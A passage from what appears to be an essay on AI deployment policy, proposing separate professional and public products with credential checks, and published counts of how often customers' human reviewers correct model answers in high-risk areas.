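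One way companies can act on the differences between professionals and the public is to offer them separate products. Anthropic already runs verification programmes through which security and life science specialists can apply for access with adjusted safeguards. A medical product could show doctors the evidence before the conclusion, since they are trained to read it, and give patients a plainer answer and a quick way to reach a nurse. But a company could end up using a professional product to sell weaker safeguards to anyone with a professional title, so it would have to check credentials and monitor how people use the product.

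Published monitoring would build more trust than policy wording. Anthropic already publishes reports on how people misuse its models, but an AI company has little way to see whether a customer's qualified reviewer reads the model's output. It could require customers in high-risk areas to record how often their reviewers change an answer, and publish the totals. In the example above, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors would correct 120 of the 10,000 answers. If a customer reported no corrections in 10,000 answers, either its AI would be nearly perfect or its reviewers would not be reading the answers.
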